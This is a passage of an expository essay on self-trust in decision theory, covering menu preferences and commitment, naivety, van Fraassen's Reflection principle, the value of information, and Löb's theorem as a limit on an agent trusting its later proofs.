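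Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu has two options, the first dish and a lottery with an even chance of the second or third. We then add a lottery with an even chance of the first or second dish. Under the first list of tastes, the menu is worth 5 with or without the new lottery. The second list includes a taste that values the second dish at 2, the first at 1 and the third at 0. Under that taste, the new lottery is worth 1.5 and both original options are worth 1, so adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5.

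When menus include lotteries, the agent's ranking of menus determines which tastes she acts as if she expects, provided that she would rank lotteries by expected utility under each taste. The conditions for this are mild. Her ranking must be continuous, and she must not care whether she may also choose among the items on a menu by tossing a coin. Someone who expects to maximise expected utility later will not care, because a mixture of two items is never better than the better of the two. The number of these tastes then measures how uncertain she is about her later preferences.

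We still can't tell from her ranking how likely she thinks each taste is. If adding steak to a menu of fish raises its value by 3, she could expect an even chance of gaining 6 or a one-in-four chance of gaining 12. Ahn and Sarver distinguish the two by also using how often she later picks each item. If she orders steak on half of her visits, only the first explanation fits. They also describe an agent who has overlooked some of her tastes entirely. For example, she might see no point in having soup on the menu and then sometimes order it.

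Dekel and colleagues also drop the condition that a longer menu is never worse. In their general model, some tastes count against a menu, so the more an item would satisfy such a taste, the less the agent wants it on the menu. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) later repaired two of the theorems by strengthening the axioms, in a correction with the same title. For the version where the agent adds up her later utilities, counting some negatively, they added an axiom that limits how fast a menu's value can change as its contents change. That version doesn't need the extra axiom if longer menus are never worse.

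Dekel and colleagues offer the model partly as a way to handle contingencies that the agent can't foresee, like the Sirens' song that was missing from the sailors' decision tree. The agent may be unable to list what could happen but still behave as if she had listed how much she might come to like each action. They take no position on whether she really foresees these possibilities.

### The cost of resisting

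In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), Gul and Pesendorfer use menus to study someone who wants fewer options. In the morning she decides where to have lunch. She thinks a salad would be better for her than a burger, but she knows a burger will tempt her if it is on the menu.

Each meal has two numbers. Its commitment utility *u* is what it is worth to her if it is the only meal available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. She values a menu *A* at

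*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*),

where *x* and *y* each range over the items on the menu. She later chooses the item with the highest *u* + *v*. The most tempting item on the menu determines the second term. If she chooses something less tempting, she pays the difference in *v* as the cost of self-control.

In this example, the salad has a commitment utility of 10 and a temptation utility of 0, and the burger has a commitment utility of 6 and a temptation utility of 3.

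| Menu | She eats | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Burger | Burger | 9 | 3 | 6 |

She eats the salad whether or not the burger is available, but having to resist the burger lowers the menu's value by 3. If the burger's temptation were 5, its total would be 11 and she would give in. The menu with both meals would then be worth 11 − 5 = 6, the same as the burger alone. We can therefore tell from her ranking of the menus whether she expects to resist. She prefers the menu with both meals to the burger alone if she does, and is indifferent between them if she doesn't.

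Gul and Pesendorfer show that a ranking of menus fits their formula if and only if it meets four conditions. Three are standard. The ranking must be complete and transitive, be continuous, and satisfy a version of the independence axiom for menus. The fourth, set betweenness, requires that if the agent likes menu *A* at least as much as menu *B*, she ranks the combined menu no higher than *A* and no lower than *B*. Someone who never felt tempted would think the combined menu as good as *A*.

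Set betweenness follows if unchosen options can only do harm and only the most tempting option on the menu does so. The second assumption is easy to doubt. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which a person may crave something sweet or something salty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy snack is worth 10. On half of all days a sweet snack would tempt her, and on the other days a salty one would. Resisting the temptation would reduce the value by 3. Adding either unhealthy snack to the healthy one gives a menu worth 8.5. Adding both gives a menu worth 7, because one of them tempts her every day. The combined menu is worse than either menu with only one unhealthy snack, which violates set betweenness.

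Gul and Pesendorfer knew that random temptation could have this effect. They excluded it to keep their model close to the standard one, so that temptation alone would explain any difference in behaviour. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the condition is too restrictive.

Gul and Pesendorfer say that their agent is dynamically consistent, even though she wants to remove an option. They define her preferences over pairs of a menu and a meal eaten from it. Both in the morning and at lunchtime, she prefers eating salad from a menu without a burger to eating salad from a menu with one, and when both are on the menu, she prefers eating the salad to eating the burger. Her preferences never change, so she has no need to constrain a later self who would want something different.

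This interpretation is harder to test when resisting takes so much effort that she always gives in, because she then behaves just like one of Strotz's sophisticated choosers, whose preferences do change. On Strotz's account, removing the burger helps her morning self but harms her lunchtime self, whereas on Gul and Pesendorfer's it simply makes her better off.

### Finding naivety without a formula

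Comparing a person's actual and expected β measures her naivety only if the β model describes her. In *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), Ahn, Iijima and colleagues avoid relying on that model by comparing how a person ranks menus with what she later picks from them.

Let *C*(*x*) be the item she eventually picks from menu *x*. She is sophisticated if, for every menu *x*, she is indifferent in advance between having the menu and being committed to *C*(*x*). She is naive if, for every menu, she likes having the menu at least as much as being committed to *C*(*x*), and strictly naive if she also likes having some menu more than the commitment. If her choice varies between occasions, a lottery that yields each item as often as she picks it replaces *C*(*x*).

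The present-biased chooser has to pick between the 10 and the later 15. On day 0 she values that menu at 5 if she is sophisticated and at 7.5 if she is naive, so the naive chooser overvalues the freedom to choose by 2.5.

The definition also helps compare people. In his lecture slides *Behavioral Characterizations of Naivete*, Sarver (2024), one of the paper's authors, describes two people with $100 each. Each can lock the money away at 2 per cent interest or keep it in an open account that pays 3 per cent if they leave it there. Neither discounts the future when planning.

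| | Actual β | Expected β | Expects to | Picks | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First saver | 0 | 0.9 | Spend at once | The lock | $102 |
| Second saver | 0.9 | 0.98 | Save | The open account | $100 |

With the open account, both savers would spend the $100 at once, since a β of 0.9 makes $103 later worth only $92.70. The first knows she would spend the money and takes the lock, while the second thinks she would save it and turns the lock down. Yet the first would seem more naive if naivety were measured by the size of the error, since she misjudges her β by 0.9 and the second misjudges hers by only 0.08.

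Ahn and colleagues therefore call one person more naive than another if she turns down every beneficial commitment that the other turns down. When both people are naive in the β model and have the same preferences in advance, this means the more naive one has an actual β at least as low and an expected β at least as high. Anyone who is naive also counts as at least as naive as someone who is sophisticated. Neither of the two savers is more naive than the other in this sense, because the second would do better in some other decisions.

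A company can profit when customers overvalue their freedom to choose. Sarver adapts a model of gym contracts that DellaVigna and Malmendier published in 2004. Suppose a visit costs the gym 6 to provide and brings health benefits worth 10 later. A customer has a β of 0.5 but expects it to be 0.8. The gym charges slightly more than 5 per visit. She expects the benefits to feel like 8 on the day, so she thinks she will go. The contract therefore seems worth almost 5 to her, and she will pay that much in dues. On the day, the benefits feel like 5, so she stays at home. The gym keeps her dues without having to provide a visit. If it lowered the price just enough to make her go, it would earn only 4.

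These tests assume that options a person doesn't choose have no effect on her, which isn't true for Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. She values a menu of salad and burger at 7 and a commitment to salad at 10, although she will eat the salad either way. By Ahn and colleagues' definitions she is neither sophisticated nor naive, even though she predicted her lunch correctly. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2020) give a separate definition for people who find self-control difficult. Le Yaouanq instead considers the effort of deciding, and works out when it could explain why someone picks a short menu. He also ran an experiment based on menu choices, in which partial naivety was common.

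### Who asks for a lock?

People who expect to choose badly should sometimes ask for fewer options. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, and a month later offered 710 randomly chosen clients from this group a new savings account. Clients couldn't withdraw money from it until they reached a date or an amount they had set as a goal (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*).

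Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4 per cent) opened an account. Ashraf and colleagues had also asked hypothetical questions about waiting for money. Women whose answers were less patient about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, as one would expect if they foresaw their own impatience. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer, including those who turned it down, than in the control group.

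The take-up rate doesn't measure how many clients were sophisticated. A naive client would refuse the account, but so would a client who had no trouble saving or might need the money in an emergency. And a client who opened an account didn't necessarily distrust her later self. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that the offer led married women with little bargaining power to spend 1,457 pesos more on durable goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances. Some of these women may have wanted to protect their savings from their husbands.

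Someone can also know that she needs to restrict her future choices but choose a restriction that is too weak. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which people on low incomes designed their own savings plans and chose the penalty they would pay for missing an instalment. Bank savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money.

The choice between 10 on day 1 and 15 on day 2 shows how this can happen. Suppose the chooser has a β of 0.5 but thinks it is 0.6, and sets herself an immediate fine of 1.5 for taking the 10. She expects to value taking the 10 at 8.5 and waiting at 9, so she expects to wait. When day 1 comes, she values waiting at only 7.5, so she takes the 10 and pays the fine. A fully naive chooser would also have taken the 10 but wouldn't have set a fine, so partial self-knowledge leaves this chooser 1.5 worse off than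 having none.

A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether demand for commitment shows self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) offered gym members contracts that imposed a penalty or a restriction, with no chance of financial gain. Many of the 1,248 participants accepted contracts to go to the gym more often, and these contracts did increase exercise. But about half of those who accepted one also accepted a contract to go less often. It's hard to see how fear of one's own laziness could explain both decisions.

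Carrera and colleagues measured time inconsistency separately and found that neither people's actual inconsistency nor the inconsistency they perceived in themselves strongly predicted whether they took a contract. Demand for the contracts fell when participants received information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, though it would be expected to rise in a model where present-biased people want commitment because they foresee their bias. They also estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that paying people a fixed amount per visit would have produced the same increase in exercise more efficiently.

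These results make it unsafe to infer that a person who asks to have her options restricted has correctly predicted her later behaviour. They don't rule out that some people use commitment wisely, and a gym contract differs from a savings account.

### What a ranking of menus says about self-trust

Choosing a menu with only one item commits a person to that item later. She has self-trust, relative to such commitments, if she values the full menu at least as highly as any one of its items alone. The woman booking dinner has it, because the full menu is worth 10 to her and each dish alone is worth 7. Kreps's agent always has it, because she never thinks a shorter menu is better. The sophisticated chooser with a present bias lacks it, and the naive chooser has it only because she is wrong about what she will do.

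Gul and Pesendorfer's diner prefers a menu with only salad to one that also has a burger, although she approves of what she will order from the longer menu. If a friend offered to make sure she ordered the salad, but the burger stayed on the menu and tempted her just as much, the offer would not help her, because she will order the salad anyway. She has self-trust relative to changes that only replace her action, but not relative to changes that remove options. Someone who wants a shorter menu may therefore be uncomfortable with temptation without distrusting her later choice.

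Menus can also partly describe the woman with the two boxes. When her later self is right 90 per cent of the time, having both boxes available is worth 9 to her and each box alone is worth 5. Kreps's formula gives the same values for someone with two equally likely future tastes, one that values red at 9 and blue at 1, and one that values them the other way round. The two people would therefore rank these menus identically. But the woman knows she will want the prize, and is unsure which box to choose because she doesn't yet know the result of a calculation.

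The difference matters when one option has two descriptions. In these models, a menu consists of the things on it, regardless of how they are described. If the digit is even, "the red box" and "the box with the prize" are the same box, so the models require the agent to value them equally. But in the morning the woman values the first at 5 and the second at 10, because she hasn't worked out that they are the same. A theory of menus that requires her to value them equally assumes she has already done the calculation.

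A new conclusion can also be mistaken in a way that a new taste can't. If the diner finds that she is in the mood for fish, that settles which dish she wants. The woman with the boxes may finish her calculation and still be wrong about where the prize is, so if she leaves the choice until the evening, she is relying on what she will believe then.

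## Trusting one's later beliefs

In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how a person's present beliefs should relate to the beliefs she will have later. Let *P*₀ be her probabilities now and *P*₁ her probabilities at some later time. His principle, called Reflection, is

*P*₀(*A* | *P*₁(*A*) = *x*) = *x*.

In words, on the supposition that she will later give *A* a probability of *x*, she should give *A* that probability now. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2023) restricts the principle to values of *x* that she thinks have some chance of coming up. The principle is a strict form of belief trust, since she treats her later self as an expert on every question.

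A patient thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she has an illness. She can have a test that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not she is ill. Of a hundred patients like her, 30 are ill and 27 of those test positive, while 70 are healthy and 7 of those test positive. A positive result should therefore raise her probability of illness to 27/34, or about 0.79, and a negative one should lower it to 3/66, or about 0.05. If she is told only that she will think illness 79 per cent likely this evening, she should think it 79 per cent likely now, because she will have that belief only if the test is positive.

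If Reflection holds, her present probability is also the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.34 × 27/34 + 0.66 × 3/66 = 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30.

The test has a two in three chance of reassuring her. But a good result would lower her probability only modestly from 0.30, while a bad one would raise it much more. On average, her probability after the test will still be 0.30.

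### When conditioning guarantees it

The patient satisfies Reflection because of how she will learn. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves a general result of this kind. Suppose a person will learn exactly one of the propositions *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, that whatever she learns will be true, and that she will condition on it. Suppose also that she is certain of all this and knows her own present probabilities. Then she will end up with a probability of *x* for *A* exactly when she learns one of the propositions for which *P*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = *x*. Adding up over just those propositions,

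*P*₀(*A* | *P*₁(*A*) = *x*) = Σ *P*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ) *P*₀(*E*ᵢ) / Σ *P*₀(*E*ᵢ) = *x* Σ *P*₀(*E*ᵢ) / Σ *P*₀(*E*ᵢ) = *x*.

Hardly anyone is certain that she will always condition on true evidence. Briggs therefore adds a correction, *D*, for how far the person expects *x* to overstate what her evidence will support:

*P*₀(*A* | *P*₁(*A*) = *x*) = *x* − *D*.

Patrick Maher's example of a persuasive magician shows how the correction works. Your friend Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he will know, and if he doesn't, he will guess. But he is so eloquent that you will become certain of whatever he says. If he says heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so *D* is 0.05. Supposing that you will become certain of heads, you should now give heads a probability of 0.95.

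The corrected formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so everyone should accept it. But it is only as useful as a person's estimate of her own future errors, and someone who has no idea what errors she will make can't fill in *D*. If someone thinks she is equally likely to overrate and underrate her evidence, the errors may cancel, and she then satisfies Reflection without having any confidence in her later judgement.

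### Drugs and lost memories

Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that his beliefs would become unreliable. In David Christensen's version, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you are certain that you will soon have taken it. Reflection then implies that you should already be 99 per cent confident that you can fly. But you shouldn't be, because taking the drug has no bearing on whether you can fly.

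Forgetting causes the same trouble without any irrational belief. William Talbott imagines someone eating spaghetti who knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. She will remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten, so she will give "I had spaghetti that night" a probability of 0.1, which will be sensible given the evidence she has left. But she can see the plate in front of her now, so she would be foolish to lower her confidence to 0.1 already.

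Frank Arntzenius showed that a person can have reason to distrust her later beliefs even if she will lose no memories. In his example, monks toss a coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. The coin sends her by the mountains. Nobody will tamper with her memory, but when she arrives she won't be able to rule out that somebody has, and her probability of having come by the mountains will fall to one half. While she is still on the mountain path, she should believe what she sees rather than adopt that later probability.

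Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, proposes a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. Treating these cases separately seems natural, since someone who expects to forget can use her present beliefs to judge her later ones, but not the reverse.

Some alleged counterexamples to Reflection are less convincing. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small university who has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs rejects the idea that she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, as would I. J. Good's kind of agent. If she expects good evidence against the hypothesis, she already has a reason to be less sure of it. Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that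 many of the examples Briggs lists need adjusting before they count against Reflection.

### Not knowing what one believes

According to Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024), the problem cases for Reflection tend to involve forgetting, manipulation or misinformation, so philosophers often restrict the principle to cases where a person gains information. But Reflection can fail even in those cases if she may not know what her own later probabilities are.

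Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe someone who gives a fair coin an even chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain that it did. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and keep her probability of one half. Her average later probability of heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, higher than her present 0.5. She also violates van Fraassen's formula. Her later probability will be one half only if the coin lands tails, so supposing that it will be one half, she should now give heads a probability of zero.

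If the coin lands tails, she isn't certain of heads, but she doesn't know that she isn't, so she can't infer from this that the coin landed tails. She thinks there is an even chance that the coin landed heads and that she is already sure of it. Zollman and Dorst call her non-introspective, meaning that she isn't certain of her own probabilities.

This sounds strange for a coin, but less so for subtler matters. A doctor looking at a scan may be unsure whether she thinks it 60 or 70 per cent likely that a shadow is harmless. Philosophers who allow this kind of uncertainty have to give up Reflection in such cases. Still, the person with the coin seems to have no reason to distrust her later self, who will know at least as much as she does now.

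### Why free information cannot hurt

What someone risks by relying on later beliefs depends on what she will use them for. Good's theorem of 1967, that free information never lowers expected utility, covers the case where she will use them to choose. It needs several premises:

- She will learn exactly one of *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ, each of which now has a probability above zero.
- Learning it costs nothing and changes neither her options nor how they will turn out.
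- She will condition on what she learns, and it will be true.
- She will then choose an option with the highest expected utility, by her new probabilities and her present utilities.
- She is now certain of all this.

If she chooses now, she picks one option *a* for every case and gets

max over *a* of Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) × EU(*a* | *E*ᵢ).

If she waits, she can pick a different option for each result and gets

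Σ *P*(*E*ᵢ) × [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *E*ᵢ)].

Some option would be best if she had to choose at once. For each result, the best option given that result is at least as good as this one. Weighting both sides by the probability of each result and adding up preserves the inequality, so waiting is worth at least as much as choosing now. It is worth strictly more unless one option would be best after every result.

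The patient's choice shows how large the gain can be. Treatment is unpleasant but always works, so it is worth 6 to her whether or not she is ill. Going without treatment is worth 10 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill.

| What she knows | Treatment | No treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 6 | 7 | No treatment |
| Positive result (probability 0.34) | 6 | 2.06 | Treatment |
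| Negative result (probability 0.66) | 6 | 9.55 | No treatment |

Without the test, the best she can do is 7. With it, she will have the treatment after a positive result and go without after a negative one, which is worth

0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 9.55 = 8.34.

She should have the test if it is free, and she would give up as much as 1.34 to get it.

The proof uses conditioning only to ensure that her later estimates are ones she would now accept. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a short version that uses Reflection instead. On the supposition that her later probabilities will be *Q*, Reflection requires her to assign each option the expected value it has under *Q*. Whichever option her later self ranks highest is therefore also the one she now ranks highest on that supposition. The argument holds however she comes to have *Q*, provided that she satisfies Reflection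 towards it on everything that affects the outcomes.

### Letting someone else decide

Reflection is enough to make a later self worth waiting for, but the coin case suggests that it isn't necessary. Dorst and colleagues propose a different condition, Value, which tests whether you trust someone's probabilities by whether you would let her decide for you. You value her probabilities if, in any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting her choose with her probabilities and your utilities as by picking any one option yourself. She may be an expert or your own later self. If your later self will choose by her probabilities for your present ends, then valuing those probabilities amounts, in the terms used here, to self-trust in every possible decision, relative to commitments to a single option.

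The person with the coin passes this test. Suppose she can take a bet that wins 1 if the coin lands heads and loses 2 if it lands tails. Today she would decline it, because its expected value is −0.5. Tomorrow she will accept it if the coin has landed heads, since she will be certain of winning, and decline it otherwise. Waiting until tomorrow to choose therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, more than the 0 she gets by declining now.

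She could satisfy Reflection by resolving to ignore the coin even when it lands heads. Her probability would then stay at one half whatever happened, but leaving the bet to this less informed self would be worth nothing. Zollman and Dorst conclude that she would be following the rule while sacrificing its purpose. Learning to infer tails from her lack of certainty would be better than either course, if she could do it.

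Matching averages does not guarantee good decisions either. Dorst and colleagues give an abstract example, restated here in terms of weather. Half of all days are wet, and a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.2 on the wet days and 0.8 on the dry ones. Her average forecast is 0.5, the same as yours. But if she had to bet 1 for you at even odds on either rain or no rain, she would lose every time, while you would break even on average by always betting on rain.

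What Value does require is an inequality. Let *X* be any quantity that you can estimate, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the payoff of a bet. Write E₀(*X*) for your own estimate, and E₁(*X*) for the estimate of the person you might defer to. Dorst and colleagues call their principle Total Trust:

E₀(*X* | E₁(*X*) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every *X* and every *t*.

If you learn that her estimate of *X* is at least *t*, your estimate should also be at least *t*. The same holds for "at most *t*", since *X* can be replaced with −*X*. The person with the coin meets this condition with respect to her later self. If she learns that her later probability of heads is at least 0.9, her own should be 1, which is above 0.9. If she learns that it is at most 0.5, her own should be 0, which is below 0.5.

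Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent. Half of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose the inequality fails for some *X* and *t*, so that your estimate of *X*, given that hers is at least *t*, is below *t*. Offer her a choice between *X* and a sure payment just below *t*. She will take *X* whenever her estimate is at least *t*, but in those cases you would rather have the payment, so you would do better to take the payment in advance than to let her decide.

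The principle has to cover quantities, not only statements that are true or false. Dorst (2020), in *Evidence*, proposed a version for probabilities, under which you should be confident of something on learning that the expert is. He conjectured that this was always enough for Value. The later paper refutes this with an example of three possibilities, to which you give probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert's probabilities depend on which possibility is true, and you satisfy Dorst's principle towards the expert. In all three cases the expert will accept a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 respectively, but you expect to lose 0.26 on it.

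For an expert who is certain of her own probabilities, Value and Reflection coincide as long as you would let her decide everything. They can differ if you trust her only on certain questions, as most people trust a weather forecaster. *Local Trust*, a post on LessWrong, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident when she says there is a 75 per cent chance of rain, so that on hearing this you should think the chance is 70 per cent. You might still want her to make all your decisions about rain, because her other forecasts are good enough to make up for this. You would want to decide for yourself on a bet that applied only on days when she says 75 per cent, but a bet on rain alone can't be restricted to those days.

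A more dangerous form of overconfidence would be for the patient to forget how rare the illness is and treat a positive result from a 90 per cent accurate test as a 90 per cent chance of being ill. This wouldn't affect the choice in the table, because treatment is better whenever illness is more than 40 per cent likely. But if treatment were worth only 1.5, it would be better only if illness were more than 85 per cent likely. At the true figure of 79 per cent she should decline treatment, but her later self would accept it. Taking the test would then give her an expected value of 0.34 × 1.5 + 0.63 × 10 = 6.81, less than the 7 she gets without the test. Her willingness to leave a single choice to her later self is therefore weak evidence of how good that self's beliefs will be, since the same mistaken belief can be harmless in one decision and harmful in another.

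### What the betting argument assumes

Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to someone when she accepts them but together lose her money whatever happens. In 1995 he defended a more general principle without relying on such arguments.

Zollman and Dorst show how the argument works against the person with the coin. Each day she posts a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and she has to buy or sell at that price. Today a bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 50 cents. If tomorrow's price is $1, he does nothing. If it is still 50 cents, he sells her two tickets. She loses 50 cents however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she has received 50 cents and must pay out $1. If it lands tails, she has received 50 cents and spent $1 on worthless tickets.

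Briggs thinks a loss like this need not reveal inconsistent beliefs. Someone who expects to take LSQ is also open to a Dutch book, although she is right to expect that the drug will distort her thinking. Briggs proposes checking how the same bets would pay out if the person's beliefs were different. Someone who fails to condition would still lose money, but someone who merely violates Reflection would gain money in some situations where her later beliefs turned out differently. Briggs takes a Dutch book of the second kind to reveal "self-doubt", a suspicion that one will fail to condition, which is often reasonable.

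This answer fits people who expect to be drugged better than it fits the person with the coin, whose problem is that she won't know what she believes. Zollman and Dorst focus instead on what the bookmaker has to know. He doesn't see the coin, but he can infer how it landed from the price she posts, because he knows that she posts her actual probability. In a fair test, though, he can't know anything that she isn't in a position to know, so she must be able to read her own price too. Once she sees that she is about to post 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails and post zero instead, which blocks the bookmaker's strategy and ends her violation of Reflection.

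The same thing happens if the bookmaker proposes the prices and she can only accept or refuse. He can offer a small bet to find out what she believes and then a larger one to exploit that belief, but she can learn from her refusal of the small bet as easily as he can.

To stop either side from learning in this way, the bookmaker could fix all his offers in advance. Dorst and colleagues show that he can then guarantee himself a profit if and only if the person fails to value her later probabilities. The person with the coin is therefore safe. Zollman and Dorst contrast her with someone they call unstable, who always knows her own probabilities. Today she is certain that if the coin lands heads, she will find out. After tails, however, she will forget how sure she was of this and think there is an even chance that it landed heads without her noticing. The bookmaker offers her one bet today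 and another tomorrow:

| | Heads, and she finds out | Heads, and she doesn't | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −1 | −100 | 2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

Today she gives the middle column a probability of zero, so the first bet is worth 0.5 to her and she takes it. Tomorrow she will either be certain that the second bet is worth 0 or think it has an even chance of winning 7 or losing 3. She accepts it in both cases and loses overall whatever happens, and her beliefs fail every version of the test.

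So for someone who may not know her own probabilities, the betting argument's support for Reflection depends on whether she reliably acts on them and knows that she does. If so, she can learn what she believes by watching what she does, but otherwise she may go on violating Reflection. Zollman and Dorst think the latter is realistic because people's actions don't always match their beliefs. Someone who is 40 per cent confident may occasionally accept a bet that suits a person who is 50 per cent confident, so accepting it doesn't show how confident she is.

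Noise makes the betting argument harder to state. Someone who gave heads and tails a probability of 0.75 each would have inconsistent beliefs, but if she sometimes refused bets at random, no set of bets would be certain to lose her money. Zollman and Dorst consider judging people by the probabilities underneath the noise, which would again lead to Value, but they leave open whether this is the right standard. Either way, Value is the more useful condition for an agent deciding whether to leave a choice until later, because it is about what she expects to gain by waiting.

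### From beliefs to actions

Good's theorem and Value both assume that the later self will act on her beliefs and pursue the same ends as the earlier self. Belief trust doesn't guarantee either assumption, and without them it gives the patient no reason to trust what she will do.

Suppose she will condition perfectly on the test result, so that Reflection holds, but she knows how she reacts to news from doctors. A positive result will frighten her into avoiding the hospital. A negative one will make her so anxious about missed diagnoses that she insists on treatment, even though she will know that she is probably healthy. Of a hundred patients who act this way, 66 test negative and have the treatment, which is worth 6 each. The other 34 go without, and only the 7 healthy ones get 10. The test is then worth

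0.66 × 6 + 0.07 × 10 = 4.66.

Without the test she would get 7, so she should refuse it even though it is free and she fully trusts the beliefs it would give her. Suppose instead that she isn't sure how she will react, and that she will follow the result with probability *q* and act against it with probability 1 − *q*. The test is then worth 8.34*q* + 4.66(1 − *q*), which is at least 7 only if *q* is at least about 0.64.

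She could also ask her doctor to read the result and act on it without consulting her, which would be worth the full 8.34. The doctor would use the same probabilities that she would have had in the evening, so she was not objecting to what the test would lead her to believe.

Information can also become useless to a person when what she wants changes. Once being on the ridge had changed what the walker wanted, she would cross in any weather, so knowing the weather would not affect her decision.

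If the patient's later self chooses by her beliefs and wants what the patient wants now, belief trust gives the patient good reason to leave the choice to her. The patient can check this with a short calculation because the test has only two results and she knows what each would show. Someone whose later beliefs will come from further thinking can't list the possible results in this way, so she needs other grounds for trusting those beliefs. Logical induction, a theory of how a limited reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, offers some.

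## Trusting one's later reasoning

The woman with the two boxes was willing to leave the choice to a later self who would be right nine times in ten. Suppose instead that she opens a box only if she has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that it contains the prize, and otherwise opens neither. She will use the same rule and axioms this evening. This morning, she will leave the choice to her later self only if she can prove that she won't open the empty box this evening.

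She knows that if her later self opens the red box, then "the prize is in the red box" is provable. To approve of that choice in advance, she has to infer from this that the prize really is in the red box. She needs the same inference for the blue box, because she hasn't calculated the digit and can't tell which box her later self will open. Axioms are sound if everything provable from them is true, so she needs two small instances of the soundness of her own axioms. If her axioms are consistent, she can't prove both instances, even though she is willing to act on whatever she proves from those axioms.

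### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any standard set of axioms strong enough for the arithmetic of whole numbers, such as Peano arithmetic. Let □φ stand for "φ is provable from these axioms". Löb's theorem is that if □φ → φ is provable, then φ is provable too. So a person using these axioms can prove "if this is provable, then it is true" only about statements she could also prove outright.

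Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, goes through the proof line by line. It rests on three facts about provability:

- If φ is provable, then □φ is provable, because anyone can check a proof mechanically.
- If φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then so is ψ, and this fact is itself provable.
- The first fact is also provable, which gives □φ → □□φ.

The proof also needs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". This looks circular, but Kurt Gödel had found a way to construct sentences of arithmetic that refer to their own provability. The argument then goes like this:

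1. Suppose that □φ → φ is provable.
2. If ψ is provable, then so is "if ψ is provable, then φ", because the two are equivalent.
3. If ψ is provable, then it is also provable that ψ is provable.
4. From lines 2 and 3, if ψ is provable, then φ is provable.
5. From lines 1 and 4, if ψ is provable, then φ.
6. Line 5 is equivalent to ψ, so ψ is provable.
7. From lines 5 and 6, φ.

Given the supposition in line 1, the axioms are enough to prove every later line, including φ.

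Let φ be "the prize is in the red box". If the woman could prove this morning that if φ is provable, then φ is true, then by Löb's theorem she could prove φ. If she could do the same for the blue box, she could prove that the prize is there too, which is a contradiction. So if her axioms are consistent, she can prove that such a proof would be correct for at most one box, and only if she could already prove that the prize is in that box. She therefore can't meet the Vingean principle, because she can approve of her later choice only if she could already prove what it should be.

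She could limit her later self to proofs of a certain length and check every proof of that length now, but then she would be doing her later self's work in advance.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is a contradiction, then "if φ is provable, then φ" amounts to "no contradiction is provable". By Löb's theorem, the axioms can prove this only if they can prove a contradiction.

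Mathematicians have worked under this limit since the 1930s. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Nik Weaver credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with noticing that it matters more to an agent that has to justify its actions. He describes a machine that may act only once it has verified some condition. It builds an assistant that reasons from the same axioms, and the assistant reports that it has proved the condition. The machine can't act on this report until it has checked the assistant's proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine can face the same problem with its own proofs. It may have a short proof that a proof of the condition exists, while the proof itself is too long for anyone to write out.

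### Weaker successors

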